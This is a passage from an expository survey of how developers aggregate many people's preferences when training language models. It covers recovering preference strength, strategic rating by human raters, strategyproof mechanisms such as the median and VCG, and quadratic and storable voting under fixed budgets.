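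*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* uses different pairs instead of repeating the same ones. It assumes that each person values a response by a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. It also gives everyone's weight vector the same length, so nobody can care only a little about everything. Under these conditions, even one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average value. This doesn't contradict the lower limit of Gölz and colleagues, whose proof relies on a majority that cares very little about anything. Preference strength can be inferred from answers across different pairs, because a small change to the pair reverses a weak preference but not a strong one.

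With only one comparison per person, a developer still can't learn how values are spread across the population. If half the population has the opposite weights to the other half, every question splits 50:50, whatever those weights are. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution, as long as the developer knows that both came from the same rater. One graded comparison per person, in which people say whether they strongly prefer a response, is also enough, but the developer must control both how far apart the two responses are and the direction in which they differ.

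How a response's value is spread across people matters to anyone who cares about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who dislikes inequality would choose the first.

In a third format, raters pick the best of three responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed in 2026 that, in a model where people's choices come from hidden values, these picks give essentially complete information about those values, again under certain structural conditions.

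### How long people take to decide

People tend to decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover the average gap in value between two options from one choice per anonymous rater. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, in which evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts toward the preferred option, faster when the gap is larger. The person decides when the evidence reaches a fixed boundary for either option.

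Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, with η equal to twice the distance to the boundary. With the numbers from Aston, someone like Ana would decide in about half the time someone like Ben would. Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. They prove that this average approaches the true average gap as the number of raters grows. In the limit, the distortion falls to 1.

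The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The aim was to recover the average of the participants' individual preferences from a pooled, anonymous sample. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the estimate that used response times reached about 0.998, while a Bradley–Terry fit to the choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, since the choices alone already came close.

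The main condition is that everyone has the same boundary, meaning they all want the same amount of evidence before deciding. If boundaries differ, a careful rater who takes longer over everything would look like one who hardly cares. Comparing two long chatbot answers also takes a lot of reading, and the reading time could easily obscure the time spent deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but they have no language model data to test them on because standard preference datasets don't include response times.

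### Asking directly

A developer can also ask people how strong their preferences are. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* cites work showing that even a few bits of information about how much people value the options can reduce distortion in single-winner elections. It adds that people find exact values hard to report and coarser answers, such as "strong" or "weak", easier.

Some datasets already record preference strength. *Diverging Preferences* describes MultiPref, in which four raters per pair said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. On 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response was significantly preferred by at least one rater. A majority vote on these pairs would have discarded one side's strong preference. Whitfill and Slocum, who also prove an impossibility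 theorem about comparisons, asked for willingness to pay instead.

Asking raters directly how strongly they prefer a response requires no theory of how people make mistakes, but an answer must mean the same thing from everyone. One rater's "significantly better" may be another's "slightly better", and a rater who calls every difference significant gains influence without giving anything up.

### Whether one person's 8 can be compared with another's 1

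An old objection in economics and philosophy holds that the strengths of different people's preferences can't be compared. Comparisons between options, at least, can't show whether Ana cares more than Ben. If her values were all twice as far apart and her η were half as large, she would make every choice with the same probability, so no number of repeated comparisons could detect the difference.

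The methods for recovering strength avoid this problem by assuming a common scale. Repeated comparisons need the same η for everyone, which in effect treats people who choose more consistently as caring more. Response times need a common boundary, the linear model needs weights of equal length, and ratings need words that mean the same thing to everyone. The choice of scale can determine the result. A common convention in distortion research rescales each person's values so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. If A and B were the only options, that would make Ben's slight preference exactly as strong as Ana's.

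The usual reply is that any way of combining preferences assumes some scale. A majority vote treats every preference as equally strong, and Borda counts each step in a ranking as one unit of strength. Echenique and colleagues make the point using Arrow's theorem, under which no voting procedure can meet a short list of basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. They cite a 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers that traces the impossibility to the assumption that values are purely ordinal and can't be compared between people. Once some comparison is allowed, a rule that maximises average value becomes possible.

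*The Sign Estimator* (2025) also argues that widely accepted axioms justify adding up people's values. It concedes that the theorem behind this claim is about preferences between lotteries, whereas the values in the paper are for fixed outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known theorem of this type, under which social value must be a weighted sum of individual values. His theorem does not determine the weights, which are the subject of the dispute.

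The reply works against someone who presents equal votes as a neutral measure of welfare. It is weaker against someone who defends them as equal treatment, because that defence doesn't depend on any claim about how much anyone cares. An equal allowance of credits can be defended the same way, but a developer who does so can't also claim that the winning response has the highest welfare.

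## Strategic rating when feedback costs the rater nothing

Raters who care about the final model have a reason to exaggerate whenever a stronger report counts for more and they give up nothing to make it. Suppose a developer asks Ana and Ben to score the two painkiller answers from 0 to 10 and trains the model toward the higher average. If both are honest, A wins by 7 to 3.5. If Ben instead gives A 0 and B 10, B wins by 5.5 to 4.5. Ben then gets an answer worth 6 to him instead of 5, and Ana gets one worth 1 instead of 9.

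Ana can respond by giving A a 10 and B a 0, which produces a tie. Once everyone reports extreme scores, the scale carries no more information than a vote. If only some people exaggerate, the result can be worse than a vote, because honest raters lose influence to those who exaggerate.

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Averaging free scores is not strategyproof, and neither are most of the alternatives.

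### Exaggerating in comparisons and rankings

A rater who only picks one response over another can't report how strongly she prefers it, but she can exaggerate her preference by picking her favourite more consistently than she otherwise would. In the hypothetical town of Aston, four people in five resemble Ben and pick B 62% of the time. If they always picked B, A's win rate would fall from 50% to 20%, and reward training would favour B even though A has the higher average value. They would only be picking the response they prefer, so it is hard to call this lying.

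Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the incentive to exaggerate is general under standard reward training. They assume that each rater supplies a fixed share of the labels and that users bring the model the same kinds of choice that raters saw. Under these assumptions, a rater always does better by answering as if her preferences were stronger than they are, and further exaggeration always helps her more.

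Raters can change the result by misreporting their rankings. In the example with five people and three colours, red leads blue by 7 wins to 6 under the Borda rule. If two of the three people who prefer blue falsely rank red last instead of second, red drops to 5 wins and blue comes first. An and Du cite a formal result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that raters can have this kind of incentive under the Borda rule implicit in reward training.

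### A false report that moves the choice

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the worst-off rater's value. Each response has two features, which could be its amount of detail and its number of warnings. A rater's value for a response is the weighted sum of these features. Rater 1 has weights (1, 0), so she cares only about detail. Rater 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2).

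| | First response, features (1/2, 1/2) | Second response, features (3/4, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, true weights (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lower value if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Rater 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lower value after the false report | 0 | 3/8 |

With honest reports, the method selects the first response. Rater 1 then pretends to dislike warnings. This makes her look badly off under the first response, so the method switches to the second. Her true value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's value falls to 3/8.

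The example assumes the method picks a single response. If it could mix the two, the false report would still make it choose the second response with probability 4/7 and raise rater 1's value to about 0.64. The two raters' average value goes up in this case, but the false report undermines the method's aim of protecting whoever is worst off.

The same false report also works against a method that maximises the average. If rater 2 instead has the weights (0, 1), honest reports again select the first response, which is worth 1/2 to each rater. When rater 1 reports (1, −1), the second response has the higher reported average, 3/8 against 1/4. Rater 1 again gets 3/4, and rater 2 gets 0.

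Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one such rater can do almost unlimited damage under a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which adds up the raters' estimated rewards. To put numbers on their construction, suppose ten raters each give a weight of 0.1 to the first of three features and zero to the others. An eleventh gives a weight of 1 to the second feature, and nobody cares about the third. Response A has features (0.9999, 0, 0) and response B has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). A is worth about 1 in total and B 0.01.

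The eleventh rater now claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1. B's reported total becomes 0.99995, just above A's 0.9999, so the method picks B. This lowers total welfare by 99% and gives the eleventh rater a gain of 0.01.

She succeeds because the other ten have mild preferences, which together weigh no more than the strongest preference one person can report. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, the ten would outweigh her ten to one. But rescaling would not stop the false report in the smaller example. Rater 1 could report (0.71, −0.71), which has length 1, and the second response would still win by a total of 0.53 to 0.50.

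### Evidence from real raters

There is little direct evidence that people who rate language models do so strategically, and theorists mostly argue from other settings. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, mention users who give ratings of 0 or 10 to pull an average toward their own view, and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, confirmed in experiments with language models that false reports can benefit those who make them, but this does not show how often people make them.

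Hired raters often have little reason to rate strategically. OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT rating work partly on their agreement with its researchers, so a contractor who pushed personal views might have lost the work. Many raters don't know how the developer will combine their labels, and one person in a large pool can't expect to change much. The motive should be stronger among people who will be affected by the result and can coordinate, such as the members of an interest group.

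Strategic rating would also be hard to detect. Even with a record of who gave each label, a developer would not know what the rater really thought.

The faults that researchers have measured in real ratings differ from strategic rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, form one on the spot from the context, or read the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions, but none of these explanations requires raters to be trying to influence the model.

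Filtering out inconsistent raters could make strategic rating worse where it does occur. Honest people with weak preferences, like Ben, answer inconsistently, so a developer who keeps only consistent raters may remove them and keep the people who pretend to care more than they do.

### Why no general method is both truthful and good

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare. With forty raters, roughly the number who worked on InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. More data does not help, because the result holds even when the method knows each rater's reported preferences exactly.

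The proof relies on a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. The theorem covers voting rules that always pick one winner, have at least three possible winners, and let voters rank the options in any order. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, such a rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite.

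Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by turning an election into a training problem. Each option becomes a response with its own feature, so any preference order over the responses is possible. A rater values her first choice at 1, her second at slightly less than 1 and all the others at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, and the theorem leaves two possibilities.

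Suppose the method is a dictatorship, and the dictator ranks response A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method picks A, which is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to anyone else. B would have been worth almost 1 to all k raters, so the method achieves about 1/k of the possible welfare. If the method instead only ever picks from the same two responses, welfare is close to zero when everyone ranks both of them near the bottom.

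Choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule with randomness must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules confined to two options. Suppose every rater has a different favourite but the same second choice, which is worth almost 1 to each of them. No dictator picks it, and if there are enough possible compromises, the rules confined to two options will almost never select it either.

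If nobody values a response below zero, the limit can't be worse than 1/k. A developer could pick one of the k raters at random and use her favourite response. Each rater would then get her own favourite with probability at least 1/k, so the average rater's expected value would be at least 1/k of what the best response offers.

These examples are extreme, with raters who assign zero value to almost everything. The theorem also assumes that raters can have any ranking, and the two main ways around it restrict what raters can want or what the developer can choose.

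### The median remedy

The first of these, also from Kleine Buening and colleagues, replaces the average of the raters' weights with the median. Suppose five raters put weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4 on warnings. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so both favour warnings. If the rater at −3 reports −30, the average becomes −4.8 and the model avoids warnings. The median stays at 1. She could move it only by reporting a number above 1, which would push it further from what she wants.

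The full method has to estimate the weights from comparisons, which it does in four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's own comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the rater's data could plausibly support.
3. Consider every combination of weights from these ranges and, for each combination, take the median across raters of each weight separately. This gives a set of possible medians.
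4. Judge each candidate model by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model that does best.

The last step is cautious to avoid trusting a reward in areas where the data provide little information. The method needs to know which rater gave which label to fit separate weights.

It also needs two strong assumptions. Everyone's values must be weighted sums of the same known features, and the developer must be able to set the model's average level of each feature independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the best model has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Each feature becomes a separate choice between two extremes, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies. Real features are seldom so independent; a chatbot can't be both as brief and as thorough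 as possible, for example.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With estimated weights it is only approximately so, because an estimation error can give a median the wrong sign. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. The guarantee also requires the rater's comparisons to cover every model that a false report could produce, whereas most guarantees of this type need data only about the best model.

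For the welfare lost, Kleine Buening and colleagues give a bound of the order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

again leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best model. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To double the number of raters without enlarging the second term, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many labels overall.

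The first term measures how far the median is from the average. It shrinks with more raters only if the two would coincide in a very large group, as they would if people's weights were spread symmetrically. In Aston, the median favours B however many people the developer asks, while the average favours A. The median resists exaggeration because it does not depend on how far each rater is from the middle, but in Aston A is better because of those distances.

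### Keeping only the direction of each vote

Wojtowicz and colleagues get exact truthfulness without treating features as independent. They consider a deployed model that repeatedly chooses between two options, and they assume that people's values are weighted sums of features. They then summarise everything the model does in one list of numbers, its impact:

impact = average over choices of (feature difference between the options) × (chance of picking the first − 1/2)

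Suppose the first of two options is one unit more detailed and one unit less cautious than the second, and the model picks it 90% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, the impact is (0.4, −0.4). A person with weights (3, 1) gains 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, and a person with weights (1, 2) loses 0.4. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the same impact, so a developer can compare ways of combining preferences without working through the model's parameters.

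In the truthful rules, each person votes on every choice, and the developer records only which option each person prefers. Any method of combining the votes works as long as an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to pick it and a unanimous vote always wins. Majority voting meets both conditions, as does picking each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

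The result holds because a person's welfare is a sum over separate choices, and she controls only her own vote on each one. Voting against her preference can only move a choice away from what she wants. She also can't make her vote count for more, because the developer keeps only its direction.

Matching the vote shares is equivalent to picking a person at random for each choice and following their preference, which economists call random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer doesn't have to run this lottery, because a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery would, exactly in most cases and as closely as the developer likes in the rest.

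Standard reward training approaches this rule when raters are perfectly consistent, because they cannot then exaggerate their consistency. This result differs from the colour example, where consistent raters gained by ranking red last, because the developer uses the scores differently. The proof covers a model that chooses between two options with the fitted probabilities. If later training pushes the model toward the single highest-scoring response, votes on red against green affect whether blue wins, and raters again have an incentive to misreport.

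### What the truthful rule costs

Random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care a great deal and the rest lean slightly the other way, as in Aston. This doesn't contradict the guarantee of 1/k, which applies when nobody values a response below zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so a person's welfare can be negative.

To see how large the loss is in practice, they fitted weights to each person's choices in four datasets. The datasets cover choices about which of two patients should get a kidney, which of two recipients should get donated food, which group a self-driving car should spare (the Moral Machine experiment), and which chatbot response people preferred (the Community Alignment dataset, with 2,387 people after filtering).

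| Dataset | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average gap between majority and minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly split. Much of it may be unrelated to preference strength. For example, if 80% of people prefer one option and 20% prefer the other just as strongly, the best model always picks the first. Random dictatorship picks it 80% of the time and loses 40% of the possible gain over a coin toss. A majority vote on each choice is also truthful and would lose nothing in this case, but the table doesn't include it.

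The estimates depend on values being weighted sums of the chosen features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding a squared term for each feature, and predictions clearly improved only for the kidney data. If the version with squared terms were correct, a developer who used the simpler one to maximise total welfare would lose at most 4.0% of it in any of the four datasets.

Truthfulness doesn't protect individuals either. In the Community Alignment data, random dictatorship, standard reward training and the model that maximised total welfare each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore add a floor: the developer maximises total welfare provided that nobody's welfare falls below a set level. One natural floor is zero, which leaves everyone at least as well off as under a coin toss. Another lets each person lose at most 5% of the most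 they could have gained.

The solution maximises a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. On the Community Alignment data, the method met the floors but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the floor rose. Most of the loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. The same method can instead limit how much of everyone else's welfare the developer may sacrifice to accommodate one person.

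However, floors bring back the incentive to exaggerate. If the developer sets the same maximum loss for everyone, a rater who reports her losses as twice their real size halves the most she can actually lose. Rater 1 did something similar when she pretended to dislike warnings.

### Making exaggeration cost future influence

The developer needs to know preference strength to see that A is better in Aston, but raters can exaggerate it, and the truthful rules prevent this by ignoring strength. To get honest reports of strength, the developer has to make raters give something up when they exaggerate.

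Hao and Duan penalize inaccurate raters by reducing their future influence. Each rater reports how likely it is that one response is better than another, and the developer takes a weighted average of these reports. The developer then deploys the model, observes which response customers preferred, and reduces each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of their report.

Under squared error, a rater expects to lose the least weight by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes that the chance is 70%. If she reports 0.7, her expected error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, it is 0.3. Hao and Duan prove that truthful reports are best for raters who want to maximize their total weight over time. They also prove that the developer's average accuracy approaches that of the best single rater, which doesn't happen if every rater keeps the same weight.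 *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) also adjusts weights over time, on the grounds that paying mobile users for every query would be costly.

In this model, raters want weight for its own sake, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about how the final model behaves. The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the median. Hao and Duan find that the median is not truthful, because only the rater whose report lands in the middle has any influence. Their raters all converge on the same number, which may be unrelated to what they believe.

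Hao and Duan tested the scheme only in simulation, with randomly generated raters and outcomes. The scheme also needs an outcome to check reports against, so it suits raters who supply evidence about what customers will like. On a contested question of values, it would treat a rater who honestly disagrees with most customers as inaccurate and reduce her weight each round.

### Charging raters for their influence

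The other approach is to charge money. The standard design is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, under which people pay for the harm that their participation does to everyone else. Suppose Ana prefers A by $8 and two people like Ben each prefer B by $1, so A wins. Without Ana, B would have won and the others would have been $2 better off in total, so she pays $2. The others pay nothing, because the result would be the same without either of them.

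If one of the others claims to prefer B by $8, B wins by $9 to $8. The rest of the group report preferring A by $7 overall, so he pays $7 for an improvement worth $1 to him. The charge makes each person pay what their influence costs the others, so nobody gains by distorting the result.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to raters who divide 100% between two answers. It begins with a rule that takes the lowest share anyone gave each answer and rescales the two shares to add up to 100%. Suppose one rater honestly reports 60% and 40%, and everyone else reports 20% and 80%. The lowest shares are 20% and 40%, so the result is one third and two thirds. If the first rater instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result is exactly 60% and 40%, her true opinion, no matter how many people disagree with her.

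To remove the incentive to misreport, Park and colleagues charge each rater for the effect of her report on the others. They add up the distances between the result and the other raters' opinions. The charge is the amount by which this total exceeds the lowest total the others could have had without her. They prove that truthful reporting is then always best, provided that raters care about the distance between the result and their own opinion in the way the model assumes. They suggest a government could impose the charge as a tax, or a company could deduct it from raters' pay.

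Payments fit more naturally in the setting that Sun and colleagues study. Their raters are groups of clients, such as several hospitals that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward for every response. Without payments, a group that gives every response some positive value, and doesn't value them all equally, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report. Sun and colleagues extend VCG to include the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and prove that each group then does best by reporting its size and rewards honestly. The guarantee still holds approximately when the reports contain some error.

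VCG normally requires people to report values as numbers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies its use in resource allocation when people only compare outcomes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan point to complicated billing. Most raters work for pay, and a rater who could lose money by influencing the result might decline to take part. A dollar also matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one, so if raters are charged money, a rich rater who barely cares can outbid a poor one who cares a great deal. Giving raters equal credits that they can't buy or sell would remove this advantage, but they could still misreport their preferences within the limit.

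## How a fixed budget turns preference strength into votes

When raters have a fixed budget, how closely their votes follow their preferences depends on how much of the budget each vote uses. In the rules compared here, each question has two possible answers, such as giving someone the safe dose of a painkiller or referring them to a pharmacist. Raters cast votes for the answer they want, and the answer with more votes wins.

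### Three kinds of budget

The simplest rule charges one credit per vote, however many votes a rater casts. It resembles cumulative voting, a system for elections with several seats (Casella and Gelman, 2008, *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*). Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can concentrate them on one candidate, which helps a minority win at least one seat. *Qualitative Voting* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) applies the one-credit-per-vote rule to a list of separate yes-or-no questions.

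Under quadratic voting, casting v votes on a question uses v squared credits, so a rater with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four questions.

*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes a voting system for committees that meet regularly, such as the one that sets interest rates at the European Central Bank. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can either cast it or save it. A member who casts a vote gives up what it could have done later, rather than an amount set by a schedule. Casella and Gelman adapted the idea to referendums held on the same day. Each voter gets one regular vote per question and a single bonus vote to add to any question.

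### The best way to spend credits

Suppose a rater has B credits. Let u_j be how much more she values her preferred answer to question j than the other answer. A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, and p_j is the chance she sees that a further vote on question j will be pivotal. If she thinks this chance stays the same however many votes she casts, then casting v_j votes on each question raises her expected value by

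p_1 u_1 v_1 + p_2 u_2 v_2 + …

When every vote takes one credit, each credit she puts on question j adds p_j u_j, whether it is her first or her hundredth. She should therefore put all her credits on the question where p_j u_j is largest. With 100 credits, values of 8 and 6 and equal chances, she casts 100 votes on the first question and none on the second. She would do the same with values of 8 and 7.9, or 8 and 0, so her votes show which question matters most to her but not by how much. Hortala-Vallve found the same behaviour when two or three voters with partly unknown preferences face two questions. Casella and Gelman found it in a large electorate whose voters have several bonus votes to distribute.

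Under the quadratic price, a rater who already has v_j votes on a question pays for more at a rate of 2v_j credits per vote. A small extra amount of spending therefore adds p_j u_j / (2v_j) per credit. If this figure were higher on one question than on another, she could do better by moving credits to it. At her best allocation the figure is equal everywhere, which means that her votes are proportional to p_j u_j. Spending the whole budget then fixes the number of votes:

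v_j = √B × p_j u_j / √(p_1² u_1² + p_2² u_2² + …)

If she has 100 credits, values the two questions at 8 and 6, and each vote has the same chance p of changing the result on either question, then √(8² + 6²) and √B are both 10, so her votes equal her values. She casts 8 votes on the first question and 6 on the second, which use 64 and 36 credits. Her expected gain is p × (8 × 8 + 6 × 6), or 100p. If she spent all her credits on the first question, she would have 10 votes there and an expected gain of only 80p.

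Her votes match her values only because an extra vote is equally likely to be pivotal on either question. If she thought it was twice as likely to be pivotal on the second, she would cast about 5.5 votes on the first and 8.3 on the second, and someone who read her votes as preferences would wrongly conclude that she cared more about the second.

With storable votes, members instead decide when to save a vote. In Casella's simplest case, two members meet twice. Their preferences are equally likely to point either way and to have any strength from 0 to 1. Each should cast the first vote if her preference is at least as strong as the average, 1/2, and otherwise save it. At the first meeting, a member with a strong preference then gets her way seven times in eight and one with a weak preference five times in eight, compared with three times in four for both if neither could save. At the second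 meeting the average chance is still three in four, because whatever one member loses by having fewer votes, the other gains. Over both meetings, saving makes the expected benefit over a coin toss one eighth larger. Casella proves that saving helps two members over any number of meetings, but there are counterexamples in larger committees.

### A comparison of the prices

Casella and Gelman also give a formula for a large group in which each person's preference strengths are independent across questions and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. It divides the group's improvement over coin tosses under a given voting scheme by its improvement under ordinary majority voting. They apply it to the bonus vote and to a ballot that ranks questions by importance, with one vote for the least important, two for the next and so on. The formula also gives figures for the flat and quadratic prices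 if everyone spends credits as described above.

| Rule | 3 questions | 50 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote on every question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flat price, all credits on one question | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| One vote on every question plus one bonus vote | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Votes according to rank | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Quadratic price | 1.11 | 1.15 |

The flat price does worse than ignoring preference strength, because each person votes on only one question. With 50 questions, only about one person in fifty votes on each. The quadratic price does best when there are three questions, but ranking is close behind and does just as well when there are 50. A developer who finds credits hard to explain to raters might reasonably prefer ranking, at least when preference strengths are spread as evenly as the formula assumes.

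These multiples look modest because supporters and opponents care equally on average in this setting. In a large group, the two sides then have nearly the same total value, and no rule can improve much on a coin toss. Casella and Gelman also consider an evenly split electorate in which one side cares more. Under a condition on how preference strengths are distributed on the two sides, the bonus vote beats majority voting in this case, and its advantage doesn't fade as the group grows.

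### Why the square, when votes cost money

The original argument for the quadratic price was about votes that people buy with money. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) apply the idea to choices between two options. They trace it to work on how much of a public good to provide, by Theodore Groves and John Ledyard in the 1970s and by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1980.

The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018) uses an example to show why a flat price per vote fails. Suppose each additional vote is worth $2 to one person and $4 to another, so the second should have twice as many votes. If votes cost $3 each, the first person buys none and the second might buy a great many. Under the quadratic price, v votes cost v² dollars, so the marginal price of a vote is 2v dollars. People buy votes until that price equals what another vote is worth to them, so the first person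 buys one vote and the second buys two.

In general, someone who values the outcome at u and believes one more vote has probability p of deciding it buys pu/2 votes. If p is the same for everyone, each side's total votes equal p/2 times the total value on that side, so the side with more at stake wins. People reach this utilitarian result by pursuing their own interests.

Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price guarantees this for every possible set of values. If v votes cost v to the power a, people buy votes in proportion to u to the power 1/(a − 1). The person who cares most outweighs everyone else as a falls toward 1, while a large a leads everyone to buy nearly the same number of votes, so the result approaches majority rule.

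The exponent in the price of votes can change which answer wins. In the hypothetical town of Aston, one person in five prefers answer A by 0.78, and the other four prefer B by 0.10. Under a quadratic price, A's supporter casts 7.8 times as many votes as each of the others, and A wins by 7.8 to 4. Under a cubic price, the ratio drops to the square root of 7.8, or 2.8, and B wins. The result changes at an exponent of about 2.5. Eguia and Xefteris, in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, prove that in a large society only the steepness of the price for very small purchases matters, because each person buys very few votes.

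The argument requires everyone to see the same chance that a vote is pivotal. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that this is never exactly true when people reason correctly about one another. If one side has more at stake overall, its members each buy so few votes that their combined lead stays roughly constant as the group grows. Someone with extreme views on the other side might then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. But the probability of such a person appearing falls in inverse proportion to the size of the group, so the expected welfare loss approaches zero as the group grows. For smaller groups, Lalley and Weyl cite numerical work in which the loss was rarely more than a few percent.

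*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to choices among several alternatives. In this version, people pay the rest of the group for their votes.

People must also act alone, since a group that coordinates can get the same votes with less of its budget, and they must vote only on their own stakes. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* studies what happens when they don't, using quadratic funding, a rule that sets each project's subsidy by adding up the square roots of its donations. In one example, two people benefit from one project and one person benefits from another. A crowd with nothing to gain donates to the second project out of sympathy, and as the crowd grows, that project takes the entire subsidy. Raters who vote on behalf of others could have the same effect, because one person's interest would count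 many times.

A more familiar objection is that wealthier people would have more influence. Under a quadratic price, Eguia and Xefteris estimate that a US household with an income of $142,000 would have about five times as much influence as one with $28,000 that felt equally strongly. They assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. A fourth-power price would reduce the ratio to 1.7, but it would give less weight to real differences in how much people care.

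### What changes with equal credits

Giving every voter the same number of credits removes the advantage of wealth. RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting, describes this version of the rule in its guide *Quadratic Voting*.

Equal credits also remove part of the information that money provided. Someone who doesn't care much about a vote can keep her dollars and buy something else. If her credits can only be spent on voting, she has no reason to save any, so she spends them all. A rater with values of 0.8 and 0.6 therefore casts 8 and 6 votes, just like the rater with values of 8 and 6. Multiplying all of a rater's values by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for v_j by ten, so her votes don't change. Her votes reflect her relative priorities, and she has the same total weight as everyone else.

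No other rule for how much of the budget each vote uses would fix this. The two raters would make the same choice from any list of options that affected only the answers to these questions, so their choices can't reveal which of them cares more. Hortala-Vallve makes the general point that, without money, a rule can't give someone more power just because all of their preferences are stronger. He acknowledges that this lowers utilitarian welfare.

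Lalley and Weyl's 2018 argument is phrased in credits and reaches the efficient result with two further assumptions. The first is that people face so many small decisions that a saved credit has a steady value to them, much as a dollar does. The second is that society regards the distribution of credits as fair, meaning that it measures welfare in credits. A person who cares ten times as much about everything also values a saved credit ten times as much, so in credits her stakes look no larger than anyone else's. The second assumption therefore settles by definition how her preferences compare with other people's.

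Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, derive the same spending formula for a fixed budget, using a simple model that Weyl suggested to them. A rater's votes equal her values divided by their overall size, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Casella and Sanchez state more openly when the side with more total value wins every question. This happens if the overall size is similar for everyone, or if welfare is measured after dividing each person's values by it.

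In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) formally define a fixed-budget rule for a single election with several possible outcomes, and write that nobody had yet studied fixed budgets rigorously. They argue that the results for money carry over in large groups, since each person's payment shrinks as the group grows and even a small budget can cover it. Their argument works when the budget is a cap on spending money, but it is less convincing for credits with no other use, because raters will spend them in full however large the group is.

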